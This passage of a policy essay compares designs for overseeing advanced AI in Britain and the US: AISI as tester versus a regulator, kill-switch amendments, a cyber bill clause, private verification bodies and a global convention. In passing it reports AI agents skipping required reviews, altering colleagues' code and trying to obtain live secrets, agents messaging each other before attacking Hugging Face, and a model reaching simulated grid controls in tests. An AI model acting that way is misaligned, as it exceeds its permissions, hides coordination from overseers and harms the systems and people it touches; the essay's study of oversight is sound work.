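According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, the committee instead wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to give them technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

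Its main argument is about accountability. Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee thinks elected ministers should set that threshold. In the earlier example, in which a model reached the controls of a simulated electricity network in nine of twenty runs, a minister would have decided beforehand how many successes were too many. AISI's testers would report the count, and they would have less reason to distort it because they would not make the policy decision.

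The new regulator would combine monitoring with enforcement, since it could require independent verification of a company's safety claims. AISI would be a separate tester, much as NASA collects confidential reports on American aviation while the FAA regulates it. If AISI and the verifier disagreed about a model, the regulator would at least learn that one of them had made a mistake.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) gives a different reason for keeping AISI out of enforcement. It argues that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as an independent technical body, and that becoming a regulator would undermine this trust. The think tank, which consulted industry, academics and campaign groups for the paper, wanted Parliament to make AISI legally independent of ministers, with a mandate to share relevant information with regulators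 and the public.

The paper compares AISI with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, two respected technical bodies that do not regulate. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company has much less to fear from a laboratory that develops measurement standards than from one that may declare its new product dangerous. A closer parallel is the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers, although the guardian does not have to persuade companies to hand over unreleased products.

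The companies that the institute consulted also had an interest in a monitor that could not stop them, so their support is weak evidence for the argument, which could still be right. In 2026, AISI lost access to some new models even though it had not become a regulator, so trust may be necessary for voluntary access but was not enough to maintain it.

In 2024 the paper said that existing AI systems posed only limited risks to security, so tight restrictions were not yet justified. It accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for advanced AI, but its contributors disagreed about how soon. The break-ins of summer 2026 have made it harder to argue for waiting. They do not affect the argument about trust, which concerns which body should hold the new powers rather than whether to create them.

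A practical objection to having two bodies is that both would need experts, who are already scarce. A regulator without experts of its own could not tell a serious finding from a weak one. The institute noted that the government had allocated £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI capabilities and £400 million to AISI. The institute answered that regulators could share AISI's testing tools, infrastructure and information.

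Sharing AISI's testing would save money, but a regulator that relied on AISI for all its tests would rarely have grounds to disagree with the results, and the company would lose the chance to have a second body review them. The regulator needs at least enough staff to rerun a disputed test.

### If the regulator ignores a finding

Critics of separation can fairly ask what happens if AISI reports a danger and the regulator does nothing. According to SCL, the business committee said that companies, the public and Parliament were entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and "who acts when those limits are breached". Its answer was a regulator with clear powers. But a regulator that can stop a release may still choose not to, or may keep asking for more tests until the release date has passed.

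Supporters of separation can reply that published limits make inaction embarrassing. If a minister has said that no model may reach the simulated controls in more than two runs out of twenty, anyone can see that nine is too many. But the limit creates this pressure only if AISI may publish the count, or at least send it to a parliamentary committee, so the Tony Blair Institute's proposed mandate to share information matters more than it may seem. Parliament could also require the regulator to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date. Or it could give AISI the power to impose a temporary stop, as safety inspectors in other fields can, which would last until the regulator replied, so that delay would no longer favour the company.

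In spring 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down AI systems or the data centres running them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it but the government did not. Under the amendment, data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have to give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

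The amendment would probably not help if a regulator ignored a test result. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) defines an emergency as requiring "a security or operational compromise" to a relevant network or information system, which an AI system must have caused or contributed to. An AI system that successfully attacks a simulated network in a test does not compromise a real one, so a minister would have to wait for an attack on a real network.

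Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI and backs the amendment, said it would help in a case where the government had reason to believe that someone was developing "super-intelligent AI" on British soil. But as the definition is worded, such a system would apparently have to cause some damage before the amendment applied.

A shutdown power also applies only within British territory. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, the head of a British cloud computing company, welcomed a similar proposal in the House of Lords but said that Britain depended too heavily on foreign technology. His company would gain if British customers bought less from foreign providers, but his point about territory is sound. If a dangerous model runs in an American data centre, a British minister may be able to block access to it from Britain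 but cannot switch it off.

Ministers would be an awkward last resort in any case, because under the business committee's plan they would already have set the limits. If the regulator had held back because the government feared a quarrel with Washington, a member of that same government would be asked to overrule it. Publication and a deadline for the regulator's answer do not depend on one politician's willingness to act.

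### One body with sanctions

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted one body to oversee AI companies, track harms and risks, and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The body would also write codes of practice and set transparency requirements. The committee wanted stricter duties for higher-risk systems and a ban on some uses, such as subliminal manipulation. It also complained that regulators could not test AI systems before release or block the release of those that posed unacceptable risks.

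The committee argued for a single body mainly because of the problems with having many. Britain relies on separate laws and regulators for privacy, equality, online safety and other matters, and the committee thought this patchwork failed to prevent some human rights violations. It also wanted one central point of contact, because a person harmed by an AI system may not know which regulator to approach. Whether testing and enforcement should be done by different bodies is a separate question, since a single AI regulator could replace the patchwork and still get its technical evidence from an independent AISI.

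A better argument for combining the two powers comes from the kind of harm the committee had in mind. The people who know most about a biased recruitment system are often the applicants it rejected, and they would probably rather complain to a body that can do something about it. Combining the powers could therefore make people harmed by AI more candid, but people who build AI less so. Reports from those harmed matter more for problems that appear in everyday use, while reports from builders matter more for dangers that a company might discover before release.

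The main objection to a combined body, raised by the Tony Blair Institute, is that companies would stop cooperating. The committee's supporters can reply that a body with statutory powers does not need voluntary cooperation. The EU's experience so far gives them some support, since the leading companies answered the AI Office's questions. But companies that answer questions may still not disclose problems that the regulator has not thought to ask about.

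A combined body can also ignore its own findings, and outsiders may never hear of them. Bank examiners in San Francisco knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses for more than a year, but their findings were confidential, so depositors and legislators could not ask why nobody had acted. Making the body independent of ministers would protect it from political pressure but would not prevent this kind of hesitation. Leaving AISI outside the body, free to test the same models and publish its findings, would help more. This change would bring the human rights committee's plan close to the business committee's.

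In a similar debate among peers about cyber security, Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience because, he said, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and left out much of the economy. The office could recommend adding sectors as new threats emerged. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government rejected a single regulator, and that Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, citing the attack on Hugging Face among his reasons. The amendments would strengthen the existing monitor and leave the question of a new regulator for later.

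### The government's October clause

Ministers have considered intervention powers but have so far been clearer about monitoring. In early September, they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). When the government announced on 12 October that it might strengthen the cyber bill, it emphasised protecting essential services and learning from incidents. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) says that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond when autonomous AI agents cause an incident.

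A week later the government tabled a new clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. After consulting industry, ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, which they write under powers granted by Parliament.

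Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for refusal. She says a developer could come within the bill's scope because an energy company or data centre used its model. Jack Miller's *Cyber security*, written after the House of Lords had added the clause, describes a much narrower power, which would let the government gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

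Both accounts could be right if the clause grants strong powers but only after an incident. Miller's narrower reading fits the government's stated purpose better. Even ministers may be unsure how far the clause reaches. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

On either reading, the clause would mostly compel companies to give access, which AISI cannot do. The sanctions Smith describes would punish a company for refusing to cooperate, not for having a dangerous model. But the clause appears to give its powers to the government rather than specifically to AISI, so AISI, which has Britain's best testers, could use them only if ministers allowed it. If ministers both ran the inspections and imposed the sanctions, Britain would have a small combined body run by politicians, which neither committee asked for.

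Smith objects that Parliament would have little time to examine such a wide power. The government introduced the power at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected one day of debate. Leaving the details to secondary legislation strengthens this objection, since Parliament usually has to accept or reject such legislation whole.

She also warns that regulation makes companies slower to offer their models in Britain. She cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures do not separate the effect of AI regulators from other causes. Britain had no AI regulator, so something else must explain its 7 per cent, perhaps data protection law or companies' own launch plans. The EU's AI Act or other European laws could account for some of the four-point difference.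 A power to stop models before release would delay some of them on purpose, and its supporters would have to argue that those delays are worthwhile.

Miller, by contrast, complains that the clause does too little. His company monitors its own AI agents and found them skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code. One tried to obtain secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. Because none of this caused an incident, he says, the bill would not require a company to report it. Miller sells security services, but he is right that near misses are often the earliest warning. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The business committee wants the law to require companies to report near misses, which would give a monitor a chance to act on them.

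### Private monitors in the United States

American proposals often rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues have catalogued the main laws and bills.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who must have an assessment | Who approves the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
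| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Large developers of advanced AI, yearly from 2028 | No named authority |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill before the state legislature | Nobody | Attorney General |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill before Congress | The largest developers of advanced AI, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

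Under California's law, an organisation can earn state approval as an AI monitor by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no AI company has to hire it. Supporters can reasonably say that a state should find out which monitors are competent before making their services compulsory. Until it does make them compulsory, the companies with the most to hide can decline to hire a monitor.

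In Connecticut's voluntary pilot, the state can approve up to five IVOs, and a company that passes an assessment can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. Any intervention therefore comes from a court, after the harm. The possible help in court encourages some companies to seek an assessment, but also to look for a lenient assessor, as Gujarat's factories did. With at most five IVOs, the state could at least check samples of their work.

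Illinois goes further and requires annual audits. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the AI companies, and must examine how developers assess catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months to verify that developers were reducing such risks. Even six months is a long time when developers replace their models every few months. An audit of a company's methods would stay useful for longer than a test of one model, but it might miss a danger that appeared only in the newest model.

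A legal requirement for an audit does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release. Kalkar and colleagues would withhold that power from IVOs and say that IVOs should not decide which risks warrant intervention. Lawmakers would set the criteria, and an IVO would determine whether a particular version of a system met them for a particular use. Kalkar and colleagues worry about ideological capture. Evaluators and AI company staff often share friends, employers and views about which dangers matter, so an IVO that chose its own priorities could turn those views into policy.

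They also doubt that organisational separation is enough to make evaluators unbiased, so they propose a fund that would keep the company from paying its evaluator directly, and an outside body that would license IVOs and check their work. An arbitration authority would settle disputes about access, and a panel from another IVO would examine disputed findings. If a company had to fix something, the relevant regulator or court would receive the full report. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO had tested, the overall result and its limits.

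This procedure is designed to be fair but could be very slow. A company planning a release in twelve days could contest the evaluator's access, then the finding, and still be in arbitration on release day. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by proposing that "insufficient evidence" be a valid result. A company that withheld records would then not get a clean report, and any unresolved dispute would stay on the record. But this deters a company only if it needs a clean report to release its model or keep its customers. The procedure is better suited to the ordinary uses that the paper wants IVOs to examine, such as screening job applicants, than to an urgent decision about a new model's ability to hack.

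The choice of licensing body could also affect how independent IVOs are in practice. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license them. The department also houses the government's testing centre, known as CAISI when the bill was introduced. A separate discussion draft in Congress would have the centre license IVOs. If the centre's staff do report informally to the White House, officials there could influence which private organisations were allowed to monitor AI companies, even though every IVO was formally independent. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a standalone licensing body, which would reduce this risk.

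According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic's draft bill would let a government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI. The event would have to be able to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

A high threshold protects companies from officials who want to block a model for political reasons, and a written one is better than the secret threshold in the White House's current scheme. But the rule in Anthropic's draft makes the government depend on the evaluator. If the evaluator had too little time, or the company had withheld an important record, the evaluation might find no imminent danger, and the government could not act on what it knew from other sources. Most discussions of separation focus on the opposite risk, that a regulator will ignore its monitor. Letting the government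 also act on other strong evidence, such as an incident report or a whistleblower's documents, would remove this dependence without lowering the threshold.

### An international convention

American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so a British regulator would have limited reach however Parliament designed it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its year leading the G20. SCL says the committee wants ministers to publish negotiating objectives within three months, covering access to models, safety assessments, incident reports and high-risk releases. The committee does not want negotiations to delay safeguards at home.

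Negotiators of an AI convention would have to choose between combined and separate bodies. They could copy the IAEA and leave enforcement to the UN Security Council. Governments would find this easier to accept than a combined body, because inspectors could not order them to do anything. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both have a veto on the Council, so it could not enforce the convention against either of them.

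The alternative is to let inspectors order a halt themselves. That would remove the veto and the delay, but no inspectorate could make a powerful country obey. The order would work only if other countries were willing to enforce it, for example by refusing to sell advanced chips to a country that defied it. Governments would also be more reluctant to admit inspectors who could shut down a data centre, particularly one doing military work.

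Members could set those penalties in the convention, so that a finding by the inspectors triggered them without a further vote. The inspectors would then influence the outcome as much as a combined body does, though formally they would only report. Governments could no longer ignore a finding, but they would have a strong motive to influence what the inspectors found.
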